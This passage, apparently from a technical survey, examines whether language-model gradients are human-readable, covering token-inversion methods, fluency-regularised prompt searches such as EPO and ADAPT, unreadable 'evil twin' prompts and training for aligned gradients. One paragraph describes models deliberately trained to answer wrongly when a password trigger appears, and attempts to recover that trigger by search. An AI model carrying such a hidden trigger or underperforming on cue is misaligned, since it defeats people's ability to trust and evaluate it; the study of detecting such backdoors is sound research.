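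Postponing the choice of token does not explain this success. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced SIPIT, a program for the same problem that projects to a real token at every step and rules out each candidate that fails to match. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran both methods on the same 100 extracts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with the middle settings, and 96% at 30.6 seconds with the most thorough ones.

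Both methods use a target that came from real text, which helps in three ways. First, a correct answer exists among the tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about the network and its training, two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state. They also found no match in billions of comparisons on six language models. So at each position, only one token reproduces the recorded state. By contrast, the vector with the highest "positive" score, or the best continuous prompt for a task, may not lie near any token.

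A hidden state also constrains the search much more tightly than a score does. In the smallest GPT-2, it has 768 numbers, as many as the embedding the search is trying to find. A classifier's score is a single number, so the vectors that give a particular score normally form a 767-dimensional surface. Continuous searches for inputs that strongly activate parts of BERT also have no full hidden state to match, and they have failed to produce readable text. Even with 768 numbers to match, the search is not guaranteed to find the right token, because the proof covers only real prompts, not arbitrary vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski sometimes found vectors that matched the recorded state well but whose nearest token was wrong.

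Finally, a recorded state makes mistakes detectable. By the end of an extract, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed reconstructions than for exact ones. A search for a more positive review has no comparable check, because any token that raises the score counts as a success, even if it makes no sense in context.

The experiment shows that gradients in embedding space can lead to the right words. But the recovered text is readable because a person wrote the original, so the experiment does not show what GPT-2 associates with any category.

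With the middle settings, the method chose 542 wrong tokens in 450 extracts, most often failing on "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that the embeddings of very common words lie so close together that a slight error in the vector makes the method choose a neighbour. Names, technical terms and numbers have more space around them, and the method almost always recovered them. If the same holds for classifiers, projection should be more reliable for a word like "dreadful", which can decide a review's rating, than for the function words around it.

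## Experiments that optimise real tokens, and whether people can read the results

A search does not need nearest-token projection if it uses real tokens throughout, or if it forces its vectors to become real tokens before it ends. Most researchers who search this way want to reproduce feature visualisation, which looks for the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a model. When that part is an image classifier's score for a category, feature visualisation is the same procedure as generating a picture by following the gradient. The text version therefore tests the generating sense of alignment. Researchers can now find strongly activating text fairly reliably, but it is harder to establish whether people can read it, and whether what they read comes from the chosen part of the model.

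### Mixtures that settle on one word

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several searches on Imaginet, a small model that reads captions of photographs. One half predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. Optimising the embeddings directly worked badly, because the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word's embedding, where 1 would mean the same direction.

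Their best method gives each position a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary:

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\left[\frac{\log\operatorname{softmax}(x)+g}{\tau}\right].$$

The list $x$ has one adjustable number per word, $g$ is random Gumbel noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a high temperature, the weight is spread over many words, and gradient ascent can adjust the mixture smoothly. As the temperature falls, nearly all the weight moves to a single word. Because the noise is Gumbel, this final choice is equivalent to drawing a word at random with probabilities $\operatorname{softmax}(x)$.

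On average, the five-word phrases from this search activated their targets more strongly than the best caption phrases did. For the unit that predicts "umbrella", the search found "campbell lawn raincoat under an", with an activation of 17.54. The best caption phrase, "a woman sitting under an", reached 13.28. For the unit that predicts "race", the search found words for both horse riding and motorcycling, while the best caption phrase mentioned only a horse.

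This is fairly good evidence for a text analogue. Poerner and colleagues added nothing to make the phrases read well. Each of these units predicts a known word, so anyone can check that a raincoat goes with an umbrella. But Imaginet's vocabulary consists of whole words from captions of everyday scenes, so almost any output would contain words that people understand.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same method on the much larger BERT and mostly failed. They began each search with one of the ten sentences from a large collection of text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron. The sentences soon turned into gibberish, and the activation often ended lower than it started. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but was still unreliable.

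They found two likely causes. In one search, "hands" activated the neuron most strongly, but its weight in the mixture became very small early on and could not recover. By the end, the only options left were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings. A gradient gives little indication of such an isolated peak, because it describes only what happens close to the current input.

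The method did better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reproduce the activity of an entire layer for a known sentence, and even its mistakes were often sensible, such as "venues" for "sites". A detailed target also led the search back to real words in the recovery of text from GPT-2's hidden states. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a search that applies gradient ascent to BERT's input vectors instead of using mixtures. This search cannot lose a word as the mixtures can, but someone still has to interpret the vectors.

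### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, gave up continuous search and used the gradient only to suggest swaps between real tokens. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log m(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

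Here $f(t)$ is the activation of the chosen part of the model. The second part is a fluency term, in which $m$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones. A larger $\lambda$ favours more predictable text. Nobody knows in advance which value will suit a given neuron, so EPO tries several at once:

1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
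2. For each prompt, it computes the gradient at the one-hot vectors and shortlists the 512 tokens with the best first-order substitution scores at each position. This is about 1% of the vocabulary.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants to measure their exact activation and fluency.
5. For each value of $\lambda$, it keeps the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$, and these become the prompts for the next round.

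An EPO search lasts 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the prompts, which helps it escape dead ends. The search takes about 77,000 exact evaluations and roughly 200 seconds on one graphics card.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, which they also used to measure fluency. In one experiment, they looked for prompts after which "dog" would be the most likely next token, and rejected any prompt that contained "dog". They measured success by the margin between the model's raw score for "dog" and its raw score for the highest-scoring other token. A margin of $d$ means "dog" is $e^d$ times as probable as that token.

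| Prompt | Margin | Probability of "dog" relative to the best alternative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 0.2 times | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 2.6 times | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 26 times | 208 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 101 times | 18,840 |

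Real 12-token extracts from Pythia's training text have a typical perplexity of about 40, and nearly all are below about 365. The first three prompts are therefore within the normal range, and the last is far outside it.

The most fluent prompt in the table is also the least informative. It contains "animaux", French for "animals", and a reader could continue the sentence with almost any pet. "Canine" appears only in the less fluent prompts, including the one that is otherwise gibberish. The fluency term rewards only good English, which a prompt can lack and still reveal its target.

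The results for individual neurons are similar. Optimising a prompt for one neuron in layer 7 produced "The reason why Dadaab was created, and the", which is nearly normal English but doesn't suggest what the neuron responds to. The neuron's activation was only 0.22, and higher activations required stranger text. A neuron in layer 10 was much easier to interpret, because its strongest prompts contained "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie example, if", also activated it strongly. Across 60 searches with different random starts, the highest activation for this neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single unreadable result may only mean that the search failed to find a good prompt.

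### Whether readability comes from the fluency term

Researchers have long given standard image classifiers similar help. To get recognisable pictures, they penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shift the picture slightly between steps, or search only among pictures that a separate generator can produce. Santurkar and colleagues needed none of these with a robust classifier, although they did start from a blurry picture with the right average colours. Their result was notable because most of the recognisable detail must have come from the classifier's own gradient. A prompt that reads well only because of a fluency term is more like the assisted pictures, and is not evidence that the model has aligned gradients.

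The gradient of the objective is the sum of the two terms' gradients:

$$\nabla L_\lambda=\nabla f+\frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla\log m(t).$$

A search can therefore produce fluent text even if $\nabla f$ is unreadable. When $f$ is a classifier's log-probability for a label and $\lambda=n$, the fluency term adds the text's log-probability to the classifier's score. The Bayes formula for single swaps implies that this sum is the right objective for writing a typical favourable review. But optimising it is a poor test of what the classifier has learned about favourable reviews, because the language model supplies the other features that make the text look like a review.

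An experiment with random directions supports the objection. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and used EPO to find prompts that moved the model's internal state along them. Random directions need not correspond to anything the model has learned. Yet when the researchers accepted somewhat weaker alignment than the best they found, the prompts were about as fluent as real text. Fluent prompts alone therefore don't show that a direction is meaningful. They also report that using a larger model to measure fluency made the prompts easier for people to understand. Changing the fluency model doesn't affect $f$, so at least some of the readability must come from the fluency term.

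A defender can reply that the fluency term is the same for every target, so differences in subject matter must come from $f$. The searches for "dog" found "canine", and those for "AI" found phrases about code and data. One result for "grand" was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which makes sense if one thinks of a grand opening. But these connections are easiest to see when readers already know the target. A stricter test would give readers prompts of equal fluency and ask them to match each one to its target.

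### Stronger language models in the search

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tasks for comparing such searches and two versions of EPO that rely more heavily on other language models. EPO-Assist periodically uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate new variations of its current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of others, then uses the diffusion language model LLaDA to rewrite the rest.

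The first task uses 205 features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the features, and EPO-Assist did so on 57%. All three methods reached higher activations than the strongest known examples from real text on at least about 95% of the features.

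Language models can help with the search as well as tidy up its results. They probably help the search because many features respond to combinations of several tokens, which are hard to reach by changing one token at a time. But when GPT-4o has rewritten a prompt, the prompt's grammar is not evidence about the feature's gradient.

The prompts did sometimes correct human assumptions. Examples from real text suggested that one feature responded to present-day celebrities, but EPO prompts that named famous people from the past activated it more strongly. An automatically written description of another feature was misleading, and GPT-4o, which relied on that description, failed to activate the feature. The EPO prompts showed that this feature responded mostly to the number "1".

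Graham and colleagues compared only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so the upper limit is a loose one, a perplexity of about 8,100. One of the "dog" prompts was full of stray code symbols and had a perplexity of 6,718, so it would have passed if both models had given it the same perplexity. In a separate check, human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy (correlation 0.94). Cross-entropy therefore ranks text much as people do, but a prompt within the permitted range may still be unreadable.

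A second task is to rewrite one sentence of a short story to change how the model completes it. In one story, a man checks the weather forecast, packs extra water and climbs a steep trail, and the model predicts whether he reached the summit "injured" or "triumphant". To favour "injured", EPO produced a sentence in which he "checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". This is close to ideal for the generating sense of alignment, since a reader can see why the new sentence makes an injury more likely.

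In another story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound". When optimising for "rash", EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". The sentence makes no sense in the story, but it obviously works because shingles causes a rash. It shows readers that the model's prediction depends partly on an irrelevant sense of the word.

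Graham and colleagues trained a few models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, such as "flower" or "blooming flower", so they knew what the search should find. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, but never found a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues explain this by saying that part of a longer password has no effect on the model's answers, so nothing guides the search towards the full password. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that there is no readable text to find.

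### ADAPT and human ratings

Cardoso and colleagues directly tested whether a fluency term makes prompts more readable. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search EPO is based on, which has a single objective and normally ignores fluency. On 50 mostly difficult features of Gemma 2 2B, adding a fluency term lowered the activations, and giving the term more weight lowered them further.

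Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then judged prompts for these 50 features and ten others. For each feature, they saw a written explanation, examples from real text, and three prompts in random order. One prompt came from plain GCG, one from GCG with a moderate fluency term, and one from ADAPT, the researchers' own method. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

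The fluency term made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the strongest real example had a clear pattern. Because plain GCG has no term that rewards good English, this is the best evidence in these experiments that the model and human readers respond to the same things.

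This evidence is limited, partly because the raters knew what each feature was supposed to represent and so were only confirming a pattern. Cardoso and colleagues also added the ten extra features because their prompts had unusually high activations, which probably strengthened the correlation. Finally, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist candidates but chooses among them by running the model on them. The ratings are therefore better evidence about the exact substitution scores than about the gradient, which the same researchers had found to be a noisy guide to individual tokens.

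ADAPT first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between token swaps suggested by the gradient and swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that they do not all converge on the same solution. On 486 features, it reached a higher activation than GCG in 70.4% of cases and than EPO in 78.6%. The raters also found its prompts significantly more readable than those of either version of GCG. However, ADAPT favours normal text through both its use of likely tokens and a fluency term in its later rounds.

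In one demonstration, ADAPT searched for a prompt that would activate two features at once, one for Marvel's superhero films and one for magnets. The result included the phrase "Stark magnet", which combines both subjects because Tony Stark is a character in the films. The text around the phrase is mostly incoherent.

Among the older methods, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in *ContextBench*, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from the tests' different rules. *ContextBench* excluded most of GCG's prompts as insufficiently fluent, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone and let GCG develop six prompts independently.

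They also found that the starting text affects the result, as the starting picture seems to with images. In 62% of comparisons, searches that began with text written by the model ended with higher activations than those that began with random tokens.

### Unreadable prompts that imitate readable ones

Unreadable text would count most heavily against the analogue if the words in it had nothing to do with the model's response. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, studied this by searching for prompts that imitate ordinary ones. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a prompt $p^*$ and collected 100 responses. They then used GCG to find another prompt $p$ that made the same responses as probable as possible, and measured the remaining difference as

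$$d(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\bigl[\log P(r\mid p^*)-\log P(r\mid p)\bigr].$$

The average is over responses $r$ to the original prompt, and the difference is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a difference of 3.7. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the responses, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a difference of 19.4. Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself 92% of the time, compared with 54% for searches with an arbitrary start. Melamed and colleagues call the unreadable prompts "evil twins" of the originals.

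Parts of the example have a recognisable meaning. "Aerate soil" is plain English, and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess contains neither "two" nor "ways", so the search seems to have recovered both words from the responses. Another twin, for a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI, contains "problem", most of the Russian word for "which", the Danish "vil" ("will") and "caused". This is mostly noise to someone who reads only English, but it may be close to a sentence for a model trained on several languages.

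The twins also worked on other models, so they cannot depend entirely on accidental features of Vicuna. Melamed and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether 14 models' responses to the twins answered the original prompts. Depending on the model, between 36 and 75 of the 100 twins received the top mark.

Adding a fluency term produced fewer strange tokens, but the resulting prompts were closer to the original than the ordinary twins were in only 30% of cases. Removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, none of which occur in English text, did no measurable harm, so the foreign fragments and symbols were evidently not essential. Many different prompts seem to work about equally well, and because most strings of tokens are unreadable, a search that does not favour readable prompts will usually end at an unreadable one.

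### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what each token in such prompts does. For Pythia-6.9B, they collected 208 machine-generated prompts of ten tokens, each of which made the model produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. They deleted tokens from each prompt while the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and roughly a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, but 24.1% of those that remained.

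Next, they replaced each remaining token in turn with each of 10,000 common ones. Replacing the last token almost always changed the continuation. The last token was also the easiest to understand, because it and the first token of the continuation usually formed a pair that occurs in ordinary text. The earlier tokens ranged from fillers to keywords. Fillers could be replaced by many unrelated tokens, but not deleted. Keywords had only a few possible replacements, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

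Some keywords had a clear effect on the output. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the model's sentence about the largest city in Arizona became one about the largest city in Canada. Across replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, the effect was modest. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

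The paper's four authors labelled each token as important or not, to test whether people could identify the important ones. The tokens they labelled important had a median of two replacements that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. This suggests that people can recognise some of the important tokens, but the four were experts on such prompts and could see the continuation as they labelled. Viewers of a robust image classifier's gradient can often name the category without being told it, whereas nobody in these experiments had to infer the continuation from the prompt alone.

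Melamed and colleagues reached a different conclusion about individual tokens. They replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for unknown words and found that this usually disturbed the twins more than it disturbed the original prompts, so they rejected the idea that many of the strange tokens could be ignored. Two differences in method probably explain the disagreement. The marker is itself an unusual input, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens. Melamed and colleagues also counted any shift in the probabilities of the responses, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether one short continuation stayed the same. A replacement token could easily affect the probabilities without changing the most likely continuation.

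Ordinary prompts had similar redundancies. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The remaining text often looked like a telegram, and the last token was again the most important. Unreadable prompts may therefore rely on the way the model processes normal text, in which a few keywords and the most recent token have most of the influence.

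Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found evidence against such a simple account. They compared how well human and machine-generated prompts retrieved facts, such as which continent an island belongs to, from Meta's open model OPT-1.3b. The machine-generated prompts retrieved the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the human ones, although their perplexity was about 75 times higher.

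Inside the model, the two kinds of prompt activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind, but at most 26 for prompts of different kinds. In a smaller version of the model, the units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many typical of machine-generated prompts responded to programming terms and symbols. The contrast was weaker in OPT-1.3b, and the analysis covered only a few typical units for each kind. Even so, a model that gives the same answer to two prompts may not have processed them in the same way, and a person who finds a keyword in an unreadable prompt may have found only part of why it works.

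### Tuning models on unreadable text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract information from unreadable text. They shuffled the words of an English text, inserted special characters, and used gradient-guided swaps to find a string from which two language models could reconstruct the original. They then asked other models ordinary English questions about these strings.

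Five models that had played no part in the search answered questions about 100 short texts on invented people and companies. On average, they got 80% right with the optimised strings, 98% with the original English and 54% with only the shuffled words and special characters. On 100 easy arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27% respectively. The search therefore added something that helped models reassemble the meaning.

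Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 70% of the words, in their original order. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems with the shortened text, compared with 75% with the optimised strings. Deleting words can remove a number that the problem requires, which makes this comparison less informative. In their example, a seastar has 14 arms, and the number 14 appears in the optimised string but not in the shortened text.

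In a further experiment, they tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They left the answers in normal English but replaced the instructions with optimised strings, with random tokens or with nothing. Scores on a broad set of test questions were as follows:

| Instructions used for tuning | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
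| Optimised strings | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

The optimised strings were nearly as useful as English. But for the two smaller models, tuning with no instructions came within about four points of English, so much of what they learned must have come from the answers. The result for Llama-3-70B is more convincing, since the optimised strings beat the better of the two controls by 11.7 points.

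However, the strings were partly natural, because the search started from the words of the original text and many of them survived. In Llama-3-8B, these words also tended to affect the model's internal state more than the added tokens did. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, performance became much worse. The models therefore relied heavily on words that people could also have read, if they had known which ones to pick out.

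## Training language models to have aligned gradients

Ordinary training does not push a language model towards readable gradients, so one option is to train for them directly. Image researchers did this first. Robust training was known to make a classifier's gradients recognisable, and they found that the reverse is also true to a large extent: training for recognisable gradients makes a classifier more robust. One group has since tried something similar with language models and found mostly modest gains in robustness, but no evidence that people could read the gradients. Other researchers train language models to resist perturbed embeddings. This closely resembles the training that gives image classifiers recognisable gradients, but they have only measured how it affects attacks, not how it affects the gradients.

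### Aligned gradients as a goal of image training

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, needed aligned gradients that did not come from robust training, since otherwise they could not tell which property caused the other. They added a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[1-\frac{\nabla_x f_c(x)\cdot g(x,c)}{\lVert\nabla_x f_c(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x,c)\rVert}\right].$$

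The vector $g(x,c)$ is a target for the gradient of category $c$, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. Each bracket is 0 when the gradient points in the target's direction and 2 when it points the opposite way. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this alignment matters. The length of the gradient deliberately has no effect, because earlier work had shown that penalising long gradients makes a network more robust whatever their direction. Training uses no perturbed pictures.

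Nobody knows the correct gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the picture to a representative $r_c$ of the category, so that $g(x,c)=r_c-x$. The representative is either one arbitrary training picture, the average of all the category's pictures, or the most similar picture in a limited sample. The fourth uses a diffusion model and Bayes' theorem:

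$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy copy of the picture. The amount of noise has to be moderate. With too much, the result has little to do with the picture, and with too little, the two terms on the right are almost identical and their difference is meaningless.

The accuracies below are for ResNet-18, a standard type of network, on CIFAR-10. One attack limits the overall size of the perturbation to 0.5, and the other limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255.

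| Training | Clean pictures | Overall size limited | Each pixel limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one arbitrary picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: category average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: most similar picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, overall size limited | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
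| Adversarial, each pixel limited | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The diffusion target came fairly close to adversarial training here and beat it elsewhere. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 65.96% accuracy under the first attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. Raising $\lambda$ made the network more robust and its gradients more recognisable. Ganz and colleagues judged recognisability by eye, using images produced by following the gradient a long way towards another category.

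It is less clear that recognisability itself protects the network. Pointing every gradient at one arbitrary photograph gave 46.63%, even though the difference between two photographs looks like a double exposure. A calculation suggests why this target works. The function $-\tfrac12\lVert x-r_c\rVert^2$ has gradient $r_c-x$, so the simplest network that matched the target everywhere would score each category by the distance to its representative, $r_c$. Distances change gradually, so a tiny perturbation could not alter them much. The real networks cannot have matched the targets exactly, because labelling photographs by the nearest average picture is far less accurate than 81.41%. Still, a partial match could give some of the robustness without any contribution from human perception. The diffusion target does show features of the category, and its advantage is better evidence that content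 matters too.

### A trial on sentence vectors

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) first tried nearly the same objective on text. They used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to turn each Amazon review into a single vector $h$, and trained a classifier on these vectors while keeping DistilBERT's parameters frozen. The 12 categories were the combinations of four languages (English, German, Spanish and French) and three ratings (one, three and five stars). The target for category $c$ was $u_c-h$, where $u_c$ is the vector of a randomly chosen review from that category. This subtraction is possible because all the vectors have the same number of dimensions, whereas two reviews of different lengths have no natural token-by-token difference.

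Under the weaker setting of APGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, the classifier with aligned gradients was 48.1% accurate and an ordinary one was 36.5% accurate. The gap was similar under Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients (49.3% against 36.3%), so the training probably didn't just spoil the gradients that APGD relies on. In the hardest test, accuracy fell to 25.7% for the classifier with aligned gradients and to 8.9% for the ordinary one, about what random guessing among 12 categories would give.

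A third classifier had an "identity" target, which was the input itself, whatever the category. It did worse than the ordinary classifier, scoring 28.3% under the weaker APGD attack. The target is the same for all 12 gradients, so it contains no information about how the categories differ. This control shows that a cosine penalty doesn't help unless the target is sensible.

Gabrielli and colleagues don't report accuracy on unperturbed reviews, so part of the gap could exist because one classifier was already more accurate before any perturbation. The categories also make the result hard to interpret, because a gradient towards "German, five stars" could be mostly about German. The most important limitation is that the gradients are taken with respect to $h$, not the tokens, so none of their components corresponds to a word. Getting gradients for the words would require backpropagating through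 DistilBERT, which the training left unchanged. The trial is evidence that aligning gradients can make a text classifier more robust, but a person could not have read the aligned gradients.

### Reading a gradient as a prediction

For their main study, Gabrielli and colleagues abandoned the image objective for three reasons. They argue that the gradient at one token lacks the context of the sentence, much as one pixel can't show what a picture contains. They also point out that a one-hot vector carries no meaning, and that a language model has one category for every token in its vocabulary, so computing a gradient for each would take too long.

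These reasons are weaker than they look. The gradient at one position already depends on every other token, as their diagram of the backward pass shows, and a reader could inspect all the positions together, as viewers do with pixels. The amount of computation is a problem for next-token prediction but not for a review classifier with a handful of labels. When there are many categories, one can sample them, as Ganz and colleagues did by using ten random categories per training step on a collection with 100. The diffusion target also has an exact counterpart in text, the Bayes formula for a single swap. A fill-in-the-blank model, run once with the review's label and once without it, could supply target substitution scores for a classifier, though Gabrielli and colleagues did not try this.

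Their alternative, Inverse Language Modeling, trains a model to predict its own input from its gradients. The model reads a text and computes the usual next-token loss $\mathcal L$. The gradient of that loss then goes back to each embedding $e_i$, where the method treats it like the model's final hidden state and converts it into a probability for every token:

$$\hat y_i=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W\,\operatorname{norm}(\phi_i)\bigr),\qquad \phi_i=\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L\ \ \text{or}\ \ \phi_i=e_i-\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L.$$

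The matrix $W$ normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The first choice of $\phi_i$ decodes the raw gradient, and the second decodes the point one gradient step away from the current embedding. Training minimises $\mathcal L$ plus twice the error in predicting the input tokens from $\hat y$.

In their model, $W$ is also the embedding matrix, so for the raw gradient, $\hat y_i$ ranks the vocabulary almost exactly as the gradient at the one-hot vector does, apart from the rescaling. The method therefore trains the same list of tokens that a person would read.

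There were three ways of choosing which tokens to predict:

- "Identity" leaves the text intact and predicts every token from the gradient at its own position.
- "BERT-like" replaces some tokens with a blank marker and predicts the missing ones.
- "Inv-First" blanks out and predicts only the first token.

Gabrielli and colleagues trained a small model, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one test, they hid the beginning of a story and used the gradients to reconstruct it from right to left, keeping the candidates with the lowest perplexity at each step. The F1 score here compares the distinct tokens in the reconstruction with those in the original, regardless of order. In another test, they used GCG, starting from random tokens, to search for a nonsensical beginning that would make the real continuation probable.

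| Variant | Decoded vector | Reconstruction F1 | GCG success | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 19.7% | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| Identity | raw gradient | 0.7% | 88.1% | 5.07 |
| BERT-like | raw gradient | 2.8% | 0.8% | 5.79 |
| Inv-First | raw gradient | 10.7% | 85.0% | 8.41 |
| Identity | gradient step | 21.2% | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| BERT-like | gradient step | 0.1% | 85.5% | 5.42 |
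| Inv-First | gradient step | 12.6% | 89.3% | 6.82 |

Perplexity rose by about 5% for Identity, 20% for the variant that resisted GCG best, and 74% in the worst case. Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't harm ordinary performance, which is nearly true of Identity but not of the other two.

### What the reconstructions show

Identity with a gradient step was the best variant at reconstruction, but it beat ordinary training by only 1.5 points. It placed 2.5% of tokens in exactly the right position, compared with 2.4% for ordinary training. In one story, a father gives a girl a shovel and a bag of bulbs, and the visible continuation explains that bulbs grow into flowers. Neither model's reconstruction has anything to do with gardening. The best variant's mentions cars and towers, and the ordinary model's mentions cars and "the shake".

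Much of the score probably comes from the reconstruction procedure. Identity started each unknown token from the guess of a bigram model, which is based only on which tokens tend to occur next to each other. The perplexity filter then removed the least fluent candidates. In another story, the hidden text ended in "They wanted to", just before "make a castle". Both the ordinary model and the best variant recovered those three words, which are easy to guess from what follows.

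The Identity task is also nearly solved before training begins. The decoded vector is $e_i-\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L$, and $e_i$ is the embedding of the token the model has to predict. If the gradient is short compared with the embedding, decoding will usually return the right token, whatever the gradient's direction. The training may therefore have taught the model mainly to keep its gradients short. That would make it less sensitive to changes in its input and could account for the fall in GCG's success from 95.9% to 82.8%. Ganz and colleagues ignored the gradient's length to rule out this explanation. Gabrielli and colleagues don't report how long the gradients were, so this explanation remains a conjecture for their model.

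Robustness didn't track reconstruction ability either. BERT-like training with a gradient step achieved a reconstruction F1 of only 0.1%, yet it reduced GCG's success rate to 85.5%, nearly as much as the best reconstructor did. If readable gradients made these models robust, the models that reconstructed better should also have been more robust.

No reader assessed any of the gradients, and even success at the task would not have made them aligned in the sense used for images. A gradient at "dreadful" that decodes to "dreadful" only repeats the input. The image counterpart would be a gradient that reproduced the photograph, and Kim and colleagues had warned about visualisation methods that look crisp because they do this. Aligned gradients should show what belongs to a category, such as the words that would make a review favourable. BERT-like and Inv-First come closer to this because the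 token is missing from the input, so the gradient has to indicate what would fit, but they reconstructed text worse than ordinary training did.

A program can also recover tokens from vectors that mean nothing to a person. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) studied models split between a client, which runs the first layers, and a server. In its main test, an attacker who saw only the activations sent by the client recovered 94.20% of the tokens, and one who also saw gradients recovered 97.38%. Adding the gradients eliminated about 55% of the remaining errors, so they clearly carry information about the words.

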